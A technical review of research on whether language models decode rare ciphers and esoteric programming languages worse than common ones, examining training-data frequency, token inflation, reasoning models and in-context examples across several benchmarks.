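Symmetry alone doesn't explain rot13's lead, because it should have made GPT-4 get the letters right more often. On likely words, GPT-4 spelled out the correct letters for only 16 words in rot13, compared with 26 in rot-4, as one would expect from rot13's longer shift. It still gave 70 correct answers in rot13, compared with 53 in rot-4. Rot13's whole advantage came from final answers that differed from the letters GPT-4 had just written.

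A preference for English words explains some of these rescues. A model that has written S, T, A, Z may well answer "stay" because "staz" isn't a word. This can happen in any cipher, and it presumably accounts for most of the 34 rescues in rot-4. The same preference causes errors when the right answer is a strange string. In rot-4, GPT-4 spelled out 21 of the unlikely words correctly but then gave the wrong answer for 14 of them.

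Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the 55 rescues in rot13 happened because GPT-4 had seen so much rot13 in training that it could decode a word directly, without relying on the letters it had written. It could then correct the answer when those letters were wrong. For rot-4, GPT-4 may have had to rely on the letters alone.

The unlikely words are the best evidence for this. GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters 19 times in rot13 and once in rot-4. A preference for English can't turn a wrong string into "xcbrouw", so the information must have come from the enciphered text. GPT-4 is also very unlikely to have seen "xcbrouw" in rot13 before, so it had probably learned how rot13 changes short runs of letters, not just whole words.

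GPT-4o's advantage at a shift of 3 seems narrower, since it disappeared on nonsense words when Musawi and Lu let the model write out its working. The difference from rot13 may be because rot13 is so much more common that models can learn more from it than a stock of memorised words, though the results come from different models and tests.

The table covers only two shifts. Prabhakar and colleagues write that GPT-4's answers were generally less accurate than the words its letters spelled, but the answers were more accurate in three of these four rows. The pattern may therefore be less consistent across the other shifts.

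### Hiding the letters

Even with the direct path, GPT-4 still needed to write out the letters. Prabhakar and colleagues changed the text prompt so that GPT-4 wrote an asterisk in place of each decoded letter and gave only the final word. Accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt, so the chain of thought no longer helped. In another version, they showed the example first with its letters and then with asterisks, and told GPT-4 to think of the right letter each time without writing it down. That didn't help either. GPT-4 often answered with words related to security or programming, such as "encryption" and "JavaScript", much as it had produced famous quotations when it couldn't decode a sentence.

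GPT-4 therefore benefited from having the letters written out, not from the extra tokens or the instruction to go slowly. The letters in the worked example mattered much less. Accuracy stayed about the same when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced them with random ones, or when they described rot13 but worked the example with a shift of 14. GPT-4 seems to have copied the example's layout but followed the description of the cipher.

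GPT-4 could decode rare shifts only by writing out the plain letters one by one, and a model can't do that while keeping its whole chain of thought enciphered. If it has to process the cipher directly instead, frequency could matter more for reasoning in a cipher than it does for decoding.

### Better instructions help most on rare shifts

Later models do much better on the same kind of test. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 18 models on words from the most likely bin at all 25 shifts. With a simple step-by-step prompt, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right and GPT-4o got 80%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 98% at its highest setting, so there were almost no errors that frequency could have caused.

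They then had each model write its own instructions for the task after seeing three sample questions without answers. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 405B rose to 61%, Gemini 2.0 Pro from 55% to 71%, and GPT-4o to 85%. The largest model in each family gained more on the less common shifts. Chen and colleagues think the instructions may have helped by explaining what to do when a letter goes past the end of the alphabet.

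If that is right, part of the weakness on rare shifts comes from a sloppy procedure that a model can fix without seeing more of the cipher, so a rare cipher isn't necessarily beyond the model's ability. Frequency could still be the original cause, since a model that has memorized rot13 doesn't need a careful procedure for it. Some errors fit none of the explanations. For instance, at a shift of 10, GPT-4o often confused the positions of "s" and "t".

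### Does token inflation explain the failures?

Token inflation can't explain much of the difference in performance between one shift and another, because shift ciphers should all inflate text by similar amounts. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem measured the inflation for several ciphers with GPT-4's tokenizer. The Caesar cipher multiplied the number of tokens by 2.48, and Atbash, which also swaps letters one for one, multiplied it by 2.44. A shift of 2 should inflate text about as much as a shift of 3, yet GPT-4 failed with a shift of 2 and did well with a shift of 3.

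Inflation could matter more when comparing different kinds of cipher. Maskey and colleagues enciphered 501 English texts with each of nine methods and asked models to decode them without examples. The table gives the share of texts that three of the models each decoded exactly. It leaves out AES and RSA, modern encryption methods that a model shouldn't be expected to break by reading the text.

| Cipher | Token inflation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
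|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 2.48 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Atbash | 2.44 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Morse | 6.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Bacon | 7.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rail fence | 2.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vigenère | 2.41 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Playfair | 2.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Rail fence, Vigenère and Playfair inflate text less than the Caesar cipher does, but the models decoded almost none of the messages written in them, so low inflation doesn't make a cipher easy. These three ciphers have harder rules. Rail fence rearranges the letters of the whole message, while Vigenère and Playfair depend on a secret keyword, which the prompt didn't give. Models can also decode a cipher with high inflation. GPT-4o did better on Morse than on the Caesar cipher, although Morse produced nearly three times as many tokens.

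The table doesn't show whether models fail at Bacon's cipher because it is rare or because it has the highest inflation of the seven. Maskey and colleagues attribute the failure to both. Models can cope with an inflation of 6.90 in Morse, which is familiar, but perhaps they can't in an unfamiliar code. Testing them on an invented code that assigns Morse's dots and dashes to different letters could separate the two causes, because the text would have about the same inflation as Morse but the code would not appear on the web.

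Other features of the test put Bacon's cipher at a disadvantage. The prompt didn't identify the cipher used for each text. It named the Caesar cipher as one possibility, but not Bacon's, Atbash or Morse, so a model could fail simply because it didn't recognise the scheme. Maskey and colleagues also capped answers at 1,536 tokens, and a text in Bacon's cipher averaged 760 tokens. A model that copied the text out in groups of five before translating it would have used about half the limit on copying. The cap can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed on texts under 100 characters, about 15% of the total, which should have left plenty of room.

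Claude's answers for Bacon's cipher were barely closer to the right text than unrelated filler text is, with an average edit-distance similarity of 0.20 compared with about 0.19 for filler. By contrast, GPT-4o decoded only 12% of the Atbash texts exactly, but its average similarity was 0.51, so it had recovered a good part of many messages.

Comparing Caesar with Atbash is fairer than comparing Morse with Bacon. Caesar and Atbash both replace each letter with another, and their inflation is nearly identical, but GPT-4o decoded 66% of the Caesar texts and only 12% of the Atbash texts. Frequency could well explain the gap, but that is a guess without counts for either cipher. The rules also differ slightly, since Atbash shifts different letters by different distances. The gap nearly disappears in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its cause doesn't affect all models equally.

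The results also suggest that output probability matters. On Shakespearean texts, exact matches fell by 0.09 for Claude and by 0.16 for GPT-4o, presumably because both models tended towards more ordinary English.

### What would prove that frequency is the cause?

Of the four explanations, token inflation is the weakest. It can't account for the differences between shifts, and Morse is an exception to it elsewhere. The number of steps and the probability of the output both affect accuracy, but neither predicts that GPT-4 should do well on rot13. Frequency does, and the rescued answers are hard to explain in any other way. The evidence is still correlational, because each study took the ciphers' frequencies on the web as they were. Proving that frequency is the cause would require varying how much of a cipher a model trains on while keeping everything else the same.

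*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examines this question for facts. It reports that models answer trivia questions better when more training documents mention both the subject and the answer. The rare questions didn't seem to be harder in themselves, since people did best on them, though the people could read the relevant page. The researchers then removed from C4 the documents relevant to a sample of questions and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, it did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Document counts also agreed closely across the four web collections they compared, with rank correlations of 0.94 or more. This gives some support for using C4 as a stand-in for OpenAI's data, though facts may be spread more evenly over the web than puzzle forums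 are.

The closest thing to a causal test on ciphers comes from research on multilingual models. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, made a copy of English by giving every token a second symbol. The copy is in effect a substitution cipher on tokens instead of letters, and is exactly as hard to learn as the original. They trained small models on different mixtures of the two and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

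| Training text | Perplexity in the original | Perplexity in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Half original, half copy | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 90% original, 10% copy | 22.5 | 32.8 |

The two versions differ only in how common they are, so frequency must cause the gap in the second row. The model still did much better in the rare copy than a model trained on the same amount of text in a single version of English, which had a perplexity of 48.4, so it had carried over some of what it learned from the common version. In larger models, or with longer training, this transfer was so strong that a 90/10 split gave better results in both versions than an even split did. A model's skill in a rare cipher may therefore depend on both how well it knows plain English and how much of the cipher it has seen. But Schäfer and colleagues measured prediction, not decoding, and even their rare copy made up a far larger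 share of the training text than any cipher is likely to make up of the web.

Experiments with controlled mixtures also suggest that frequency might matter through a threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes models trained on web text mixed with varying amounts of synthetic biographies. The models learned little from the biographies until these passed a certain share of the data, and then accuracy jumped. Below that share, longer training barely helped. Larger models needed a smaller share. A similar threshold for ciphers would explain why McCoy and colleagues found GPT-4 either good or hopeless at each shift, and why GPT-3.5 could decode only the most common one.

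Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied a task closer to ciphers. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters with two operations, one that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet and one that moves every letter one position along the string. The models were perfect on sequences of operations they had trained on, but got 0.01% right when the test combined the same operations in a new way. Further training with unseen combinations as about 0.015% of the data quickly fixed most failures of this kind. The training data clearly made the difference, but the researchers varied which combinations the models saw, not how common each shift was.

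In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025), the experimenters train a model from scratch on prompts that each use a randomly drawn cipher, and they choose the odds of drawing each one. A similar set-up could easily use uneven odds for different shifts, which would make some ciphers rare and others common without changing how hard they are.

A fuller test would be to take a large corpus of ordinary web text, re-encode every rot13 passage with a shift of 12, change the documents that describe the cipher to match, and train one model on the original corpus and another on the altered one. The two shifts need almost the same number of steps and should increase the number of tokens about equally. If the spike in accuracy moved from 13 to 12, frequency would be the cause. If it stayed at 13, the symmetry of rot13 would be a better explanation. Repeating the test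 with different amounts of the cipher would show how accuracy grows with frequency. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

Even then, the result might not show how frequency helps. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) notes that when accuracy rises with the amount of relevant training text, the model may have memorised more or learned to generalise better. Testing both models on nonsense words would help tell these apart, since neither model could have memorised those words.

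The main practical obstacle is model size. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B decoded under 1% of even the most likely words with a simple step-by-step prompt, so a model small enough to train cheaply might fail at every shift, leaving no effect of frequency to measure. It would be cheaper to continue pretraining a large open-weight model on text containing measured amounts of a shift it can't yet decode.

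## Do models trained to reason still do worse on rare ciphers?

GPT-4 could decode a rare shift only if it wrote out the letters step by step before answering, and even then it did best on rot13. Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write out such steps at length, in ordinary language, before they answer. These models decode rare ciphers much better than GPT-4 did, and on easy texts some are as accurate on rare ciphers as on common ones. But they may still need more steps for rare ciphers, and they can still be less accurate on them when the text is harder.

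### Letter by letter

In April 2026, Sweigart published the reasoning that a DeepSeek model wrote about a 51-letter message in rot13. The model guessed the cipher, copied the message with a space between letters, and decoded it one letter at a time. It calculated only the first letter, P, which is the 16th letter of the alphabet. Adding 13 gives 29, which wraps around to 3, or C. After that it wrote pairs such as "N -> A" without arithmetic, presumably because it already knew the rot13 alphabet. With a shift of 12 it might have had to calculate every pair, which takes more tokens even if the answer is right.

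The model also added 13, although the general method is to subtract the shift. Either works in rot13, but with a shift of 12, C is enciphered as O, and adding 12 would decode it as A. The model would then have to detect the error and start again. We can't tell from one transcript how often this happens, but it illustrates two ways a rare cipher could take more work.

### o1-preview on rot13 and rot-12

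The most direct test of frequency in a reasoning model is *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, October 2024). It repeats part of the group's 2023 study, this time with OpenAI's o1-preview, released the month before. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought. The company hides the chain from users but reports its length in tokens, so the researchers could measure effort as well as accuracy.

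o1-preview was tested on a common and a rare version of five tasks. The cipher task compared rot-13 with rot-12, and the others included sorting words in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order and making acronyms from the first or second letter of each word. Five older models, tested earlier, had each done much better on the common version of at least some tasks, but o1-preview scored about the same on both versions of every task.

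That could mean frequency no longer mattered, or that the tasks were too easy to show its effect. To find out, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they gave o1-preview lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters. It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order on these lists. For the ciphers, they varied how probable the decoded text was as English. o1-preview did about equally well on rot-13 and rot-12 when the probability was high, but better on rot-13 when it was medium or low.

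The probability of the text had a large effect of its own. o1's accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least likely texts to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1, like any language model, is biased towards likely text when it writes its chain of thought. It might also compare several chains and tend to select one that ends in a plausible answer.

One possible reason the gap between ciphers depends on the text is that ordinary English lets a model check its work. A model that makes more mistakes in rot-12 can still spot and fix a misspelled word in an ordinary sentence, but mistakes are harder to notice when the message is strange to begin with. We can't confirm that o1 does this because its chain of thought is hidden, but other models do seem to check their answers this way. When Musawi and Lu tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on decoding nonsense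 words in early 2025, it kept treating its answers as possible mistakes because they weren't English, and it often ran out of tokens before settling on one.

Some of the remaining gap between rot13 and rot-12 may come from rot13's symmetry rather than from frequency. The sorting result doesn't have this problem, so it is useful support even though it isn't about ciphers.

### Counting tokens

o1-preview used far more tokens on rot-12 than on rot13 even where its accuracy on the two was nearly identical. (One caption in the paper states this the wrong way round, but the text is clear.) The acronyms gave the same result: o1-preview got 100% right with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but spent many more tokens on the second letters. In the other three tasks, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens, so a rare task doesn't always cost more.

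Token counts are useful here because a model can reach 100% accuracy on two ciphers and still need twice as many tokens for one of them. But a count doesn't show what the tokens were for. o1-preview may have used them to calculate letters, recover from false starts or check an answer it already had. The count is therefore not a direct measure of how well a model has learned a cipher.

The extra work also costs money. Musawi and Lu left o1 out of their tests because a single query cost about $1.50.

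Some models let the user choose how much they reason, and they solve ciphers more accurately at higher settings. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, on all 25 shifts. It got 93.6% right at low effort, 97.4% at medium and 98.4% at high. The effect was larger for GPT-5 in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which used 19 short puzzles and didn't tell the model how each was enciphered. GPT-5 solved 50% of them at minimal effort, 86% at low and 91% at medium. If rare ciphers need more reasoning, low effort should reduce accuracy most on those ciphers, but neither study gives accuracy for each cipher at each setting.

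### Nine ciphers in CipherBank

The evidence from o1-preview covers only one pair of shifts. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of cipher. It used 262 short texts of made-up private data, such as names and passport numbers, each enciphered in nine ways, for a total of 2,358 problems. The prompt showed three examples and didn't name the cipher, so the model had to work out the rule. Only exact matches counted as correct.

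The table gives the percentage of texts that five of the models decoded. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, and the other three are ordinary chat models. All five date from August 2024 to January 2025.

| Cipher | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rot13 | 60 | 73 | 83 | 32 | 38 |
| Atbash | 79 | 59 | 75 | 15 | 3 |
| Polybius (each letter becomes its position in a grid) | 79 | 44 | 73 | 2 | 0 |
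| Vigenère | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Letter reversal | 15 | 11 | 64 | 28 | 25 |
| SwapPairs (neighbouring characters trade places) | 32 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| DualAvgCode | 50 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ParityShift | 12 | 13 | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| WordShift | 30 | 8 | 39 | 8 | 8 |
| All nine | 41 | 26 | 45 | 10 | 9 |

Rot13 and Atbash make the fairest comparison. Both replace each letter with another, and applying either one twice restores the original text, so rot13's symmetry gives it no advantage. Nobody has counted how often Atbash appears on the web, but it is surely rarer than rot13. All 11 chat models that Li and colleagues tested did better on rot13, as did three of the five reasoning models. Frequency can't explain the two exceptions, o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 68% on Atbash and 46% on rot13.

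It isn't clear why o1 should find rot13 harder. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often failed on the simpler ciphers, and suggested that they overanalyse easy problems. o1 may instead know rot13 well enough to read it without decoding each letter, and guess some words, while it has to decode Atbash letter by letter. Models in these tests often wrote a synonym in place of the correct word or got names wrong, as they might if they were guessing.

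DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on the same pretrained model, so each cipher appeared equally often in their pretraining data, and the differences between them come from later training. R1 more than doubled V3's score on rot13, and it raised the score from 15% to 59% on Atbash and from 2% to 44% on Polybius. The gap between rot13 and Atbash shrank only from 18 points to 15, but it shrank more in relative terms, since V3 solved twice as many texts in rot13 as in Atbash and R1 solved only a quarter more. R1 did worse than V3 on letter reversal, so training to reason doesn't help with every cipher.

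Some of R1's failures came from not recognising the cipher. When Li and colleagues named the algorithm in the prompt, R1's score rose by 32 points and o1-mini's by 14, while Claude's rose by only 5. The table therefore understates how well R1 can apply a rule once it knows it. Rarity could also make a cipher harder to recognise, since a model that has rarely seen it in training is less likely to identify it from three examples.

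The last three ciphers in the table are Li and colleagues' own designs, so models can have seen little or no text in them during pretraining. o1 still decoded half of the texts in DualAvgCode, while the chat models decoded almost none. However, Li and colleagues based this cipher on a puzzle OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1, and OpenAI may have trained o1 on similar puzzles. In ParityShift, Claude decoded 58% of the texts and o1 only 12%. A chat model with no special training in reasoning also had the best overall score, so a model doesn't need such training to handle unfamiliar ciphers.

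Like o1-preview, these models were less accurate on unlikely text. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude's accuracy on them fell from 59% to 25% and o1-mini's fell from 24% to 6%.

### o4-mini on Atbash

Maskey and colleagues report the clearest case of a reasoning model closing the gap. They tested o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and GPT-4o with the same prompt, which included one worked example of each cipher.

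| Cipher | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 90% | 90% |
| Morse | 86% | 88% |
| Atbash | 17% | 88% |
| Bacon | 0% | 0% |

The two models are equally good at the common ciphers, but only o4-mini can decode Atbash. Maskey and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to unfamiliar letter substitutions. That seems right, although o4-mini may also have seen different pretraining data.

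o4-mini still could not decode Bacon's cipher. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.23 to the correct text, barely above the level of unrelated text. But if the test's cap on output included o4-mini's hidden reasoning, the model had little room to work through such long enciphered texts letter by letter, as a rare cipher requires.

### Has the effect gone, or are the tests too easy?

o3-mini's score of 98.4% at high effort sounds like the end of the matter. Chen and colleagues used 25 words for each of the 25 shifts, so o3-mini made 10 mistakes in 625 attempts, less than one for every two shifts. Even if it were several times more likely to make a mistake on rare shifts, so few errors could hardly show it. The words were also short and likely, and o1-preview had shown no gap on likely text either.

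A difference in error rates can matter more in longer text. This would be true if, for example, a model got one letter in 10,000 wrong in a common cipher and one in 1,000 wrong in a rare one. These rates are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any similar pair.

| Text | Common cipher | Rare cipher |
|---|---|---|
| One word of 7 letters | 99.9% fully correct | 99.3% fully correct |
| A passage of 1,000 letters | 90% fully correct | 37% fully correct |

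The model would most likely get a perfect score in both ciphers on 25 short words, but the difference would be obvious on the long passage. Real models do score lower on longer texts. In *CipherBank*, o1 scored 48% on short texts, which averaged 70 characters, and 34% on long ones, which averaged 182. A perfect score on single words is therefore weak evidence that a model handles a rare cipher as well as a common one.

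Harder tests can produce low scores for reasons that have nothing to do with the cipher. When Chen and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a strategy before the answer, o3-mini's score at high effort fell from 98% to 25%, largely because it put its answers in the wrong format. In February 2025, Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1 five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. It failed every time, but in four of the five answers it knew the cipher and got all the letters right, and only swapped two neighbouring letters when putting them back together.

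A better test would use long, unlikely texts and record how many tokens the model uses as well as its accuracy. It would also compare the common cipher with a rare one that has the same symmetry. Reversing the alphabet and then shifting it by any amount gives a cipher that undoes itself, as Atbash does. Hardly anyone uses the shifted versions, so a model that did better on plain Atbash than on all of them would probably be benefiting from having seen Atbash before.

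Nobody seems to have published a test like this on models from 2026, or even a plain comparison of all 25 shifts. The results for recent models cover other problems:

- Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from November 2025, solved 17 of the 19 puzzles in the *FlagEval Findings Report*, in a single run. The report doesn't divide them into common and rare ciphers.
- *Rashid* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to undo an unknown letter substitution in an unknown language. It failed, and for Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French it consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. The model had to search a vast number of possible keys, so this is a different difficulty from applying a rare rule.
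- *ALICE* (2025) shows GPT-5 failing on cryptograms, newspaper-style puzzles with an unknown substitution, but gives only a couple of examples.

Codebreaking researchers have mostly moved on to harder targets. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) treats Vigenère as a toy cipher and tests models on modern cryptographic schemes. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had known practical attacks, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026). Models this capable could surely write a program to undo any shift cipher, and shifting by 12 is no harder for a program than shifting by 13. McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024 that running code might remove the influence of probability. But a model that decodes with a program no longer has to know the cipher itself, so any test of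 whether frequency still matters has to be run without code tools.

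## Can examples in the prompt make up for a cipher's rarity?

Examples in the prompt make up for only part of a cipher's rarity, at least in the models tested so far. They help most when a model has already learned the cipher in training, and much less when it has to learn the cipher from the examples. They also seem to help more with reading an unfamiliar cipher than with writing in one.

### Recalling a cipher or learning it

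Suppose a prompt contains the pair "Fgnl urer!" and "Stay here!", followed by a new line of enciphered text. A model that has seen a lot of rot13 only has to recognise it, because it has already learned how all 26 letters change. A model that had never seen rot13 would have to work out from the pair that F stands for S and g for t, and then guess the rule to decode letters that aren't in the pair. Researchers call recognising a known task "task retrieval" and working out a new one "task learning". Both can lead to the same correct answer, so we can't tell from a good score on rot13 with examples which one happened.

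On ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell how much a model learns from the examples in its prompt and how much it already knew. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that using examples in a prompt does count as learning in a mathematical sense, but that models also rely on their prior knowledge. A newly invented cipher removes most of that prior knowledge, since no model can have seen it in pretraining. But a model might still get the right answer without understanding the cipher, for instance by guessing from words that the cipher left unchanged. A good test therefore needs a control with the same clues but no cipher to learn.

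### Reversible and irreversible substitutions

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) includes such a control. Its cipher replaces whole tokens instead of letters. In the reversible version, a token always gets the same replacement, so "school" might become "apple" throughout the prompt. In the irreversible version, a token gets a new random replacement each time, so "school" might become "apple" in one sentence and "river" in the next. Both versions replace the same tokens, but only the reversible one contains a pattern that a model could learn. The difference in accuracy between them is therefore an estimate of how much the model learned from the prompt.

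Fang and colleagues swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency in Wikipedia, to keep word frequency from affecting the results. They also favoured examples containing the words they had replaced in the test question, which gave the model a better chance to learn the relevant substitutions. The models only had to answer a question about the text, such as whether a review was positive, without writing out the decoded version.

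The table gives the advantage of the reversible cipher in percentage points, with 20 examples in the prompt.

| Task | Vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 50% | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Judging product reviews | 60% | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Choosing how a passage ends | 30% | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
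| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 10% | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The models did better with the reversible cipher in 13 of the 16 cases, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.3 points. The effect is small but fairly consistent, especially on the reviews. The pronoun task could hardly show a large effect because the cipher changed so little of the vocabulary.

On product reviews, increasing the number of examples from five to fifty widened the gap in Llama's accuracy between the reversible and irreversible ciphers from 4.7 points to 10.1. But most of the benefit of the extra examples didn't come from learning the cipher. Accuracy rose by 14.8 points with the reversible cipher and by 9.4 with the irreversible one, which had no mapping to learn. The extra examples presumably made the task itself clearer. On the passage and pronoun tasks, more examples didn't reliably widen the gap.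 Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B version with both ciphers, but the gap between the ciphers stayed about the same.

These results are evidence that models can learn an unfamiliar mapping from a prompt, but not that they decode the text. If "today" replaces "love", a model judging reviews only has to associate "today" with positive ones. Fang and colleagues make the same point, and note that partly solving the cipher is enough to raise accuracy.

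Fang and colleagues looked for signs of decoding inside Llama with the logit lens, a method that turns a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. As a replaced word recurred, the model increasingly ranked the replacement above the original word at those positions. This trend did not appear with the irreversible cipher. The researchers call this evidence promising but weak. A simpler explanation is that models assign higher probability to words that have already appeared several times in a prompt, and only the reversible cipher repeats its replacements.

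### One example of each cipher

A letter cipher should be easier to learn from examples than a token cipher, because it has 26 substitutions instead of thousands. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* compares decoding without examples to decoding with nine examples in the prompt, one for each encryption method tested. The table gives the share of texts that three models decoded exactly, first without and then with the examples.

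| Cipher | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 66% → 90% | 41% → 58% | 98% → 99% |
| Morse | 81% → 86% | 42% → 56% | 96% → 95% |
| Atbash | 12% → 17% | 18% → 28% | 92% → 90% |
| Bacon | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 1% |

The examples eliminated about 70% of GPT-4o's failures on the Caesar cipher but only 6% of its failures on Atbash. Maskey and colleagues interpret the Caesar result as GPT-4o learning the substitution from a single example. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since GPT-4o could already decode two thirds of the texts without an example. The examples may instead have helped it recognise the cipher. Its recall in identifying the cipher, roughly the share of texts it labelled correctly, rose from 38% to 68%.

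Even a short example contains enough information to work out Atbash, yet GPT-4o still had trouble with it. One text in the dataset begins "The best way to predict the future", and those seven words contain 16 different letters. A person who saw them next to their Atbash version could soon notice that the alphabet was reversed and work out the remaining letters. Counting only exact matches somewhat understates how much the example helped GPT-4o, since the average similarity of its Atbash answers to the correct text rose from 0.51 to 0.66.

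Even when a cipher is common, examples help little if the model hasn't learned it. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded 3% of the Caesar texts without examples and 4% with them. In one attempt, "Success is the sum of small efforts" came out as "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts". The examples seem to have helped GPT-4o because it already had some skill at decoding the cipher, which Gemini mostly lacked.

However, each prompt had only one example of the relevant cipher, among eight examples of other methods. Twenty examples of Atbash might have helped GPT-4o much more.

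### A whole language in cipher

*Rashid* gives the model much more help. The researchers enciphered ten languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, by swapping letters within each alphabet. They swapped vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants so that the result still looked like a language. They gave each one an invented name, such as "Gerestal" for French, and told the model that it was newly discovered. The prompt could include dictionary meanings for the words in the text, three example translations, and notes on the grammar.

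These materials contain strong clues to the cipher. In Gerestal, for example, "phrase", the French word for "sentence", becomes "nyfélâ". Anyone who suspected the language was French and learned that "nyfélâ" meant "sentence" could work out six letters, then check them against other words.

GPT-5.1 didn't manage this, even when the researchers told it to guess the language, work out the cipher, decipher the text and then translate it. They tried these instructions on 150 texts in five of the languages and scored the English translations with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

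| What GPT-5.1 received | Average chrF |
|---|---|
| The enciphered text alone | 26 |
| The enciphered text, with instructions to decipher it first | 23 |
| The text with word meanings, examples and grammar notes | 42 |
| The same materials, with instructions to decipher first | 36 |
| The original text, not enciphered | 61 |

The translations in the first two rows were unrelated to the text, so a score in the mid-20s is effectively zero. With the materials, GPT-5.1's score rose a little under halfway from there to its score on the original languages. But its "deciphered" text was close to random, scoring under 5 out of 100 on BLEU, another measure of overlap. The researchers conclude that the improvement came from the supplied meanings and examples, not from undoing the cipher. They add that a model might succeed with more enciphered text, more specific instructions or special training.

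Examples can therefore improve a model's performance a great deal without teaching it the cipher, at least when the cipher is an arbitrary substitution.

Writing in the invented languages went worse than reading them. On another measure, a language model listed the errors in each translation, and a single critical error meant the worst score. With all the materials, 11.9% of the translations into English avoided that score, compared with 1% of the translations into the enciphered languages. On measures of meaning, GPT-5.1 was hardly better at translating into the enciphered languages than a program that replaced each word with its dictionary equivalent. Some of this difficulty comes from the languages' grammar, which wouldn't be a problem in a cipher on English. Even so, tests of reading probably overstate how much examples would help a model reason in a cipher.

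GPT-5.1 also answered multiple-choice questions in the enciphered languages. The materials it was given conveyed some of the meaning, but it did best when it translated each question into English before trying to solve it. It had the same materials when it answered directly.

### Rare programming languages

Like ciphers, some programming languages are extremely common online and others hardly appear there. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 problems in five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors made strange on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and programs in Whitespace consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Each prompt explained the language in full. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests.

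The paper's best-known result, from its March 2026 version, is that models scoring 85–95% on ordinary code scored only 0–11% in these languages. The higher figures are for HumanEval and MBPP, two standard Python tests with different problems from the paper's. In the May revision, Sharma and Chopra also ran their own 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, and the top models solved all of them. The fairer comparison is therefore 100% against a best score of 11.2%. A model reached 11.2% only by revising its programs after seeing their errors, and the best score with examples alone was 8.8%.

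The revision also replaces three of the models with newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.2. But all 30 scores for the newer models, with and without examples, are identical to the scores for the models they replaced, so it isn't clear which models the scores are for.

Adding three solved programs to the prompt made no significant difference to scores (p = 0.505). Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the scores in their table give an average gain of about 0.3. The paper says the examples didn't reveal any solutions, but its appendix lists them as three of the 80 test problems. If the appendix is right, a model could have scored 3.8% by copying them, yet 20 of the 25 scores with examples were lower than that. The scoring could also have hidden some learning, because nearly correct programs got no credit.

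### Rare or just difficult?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to rarity. They counted how many GitHub repositories carry each language's tag, which allows a rough check.

| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score with any method |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
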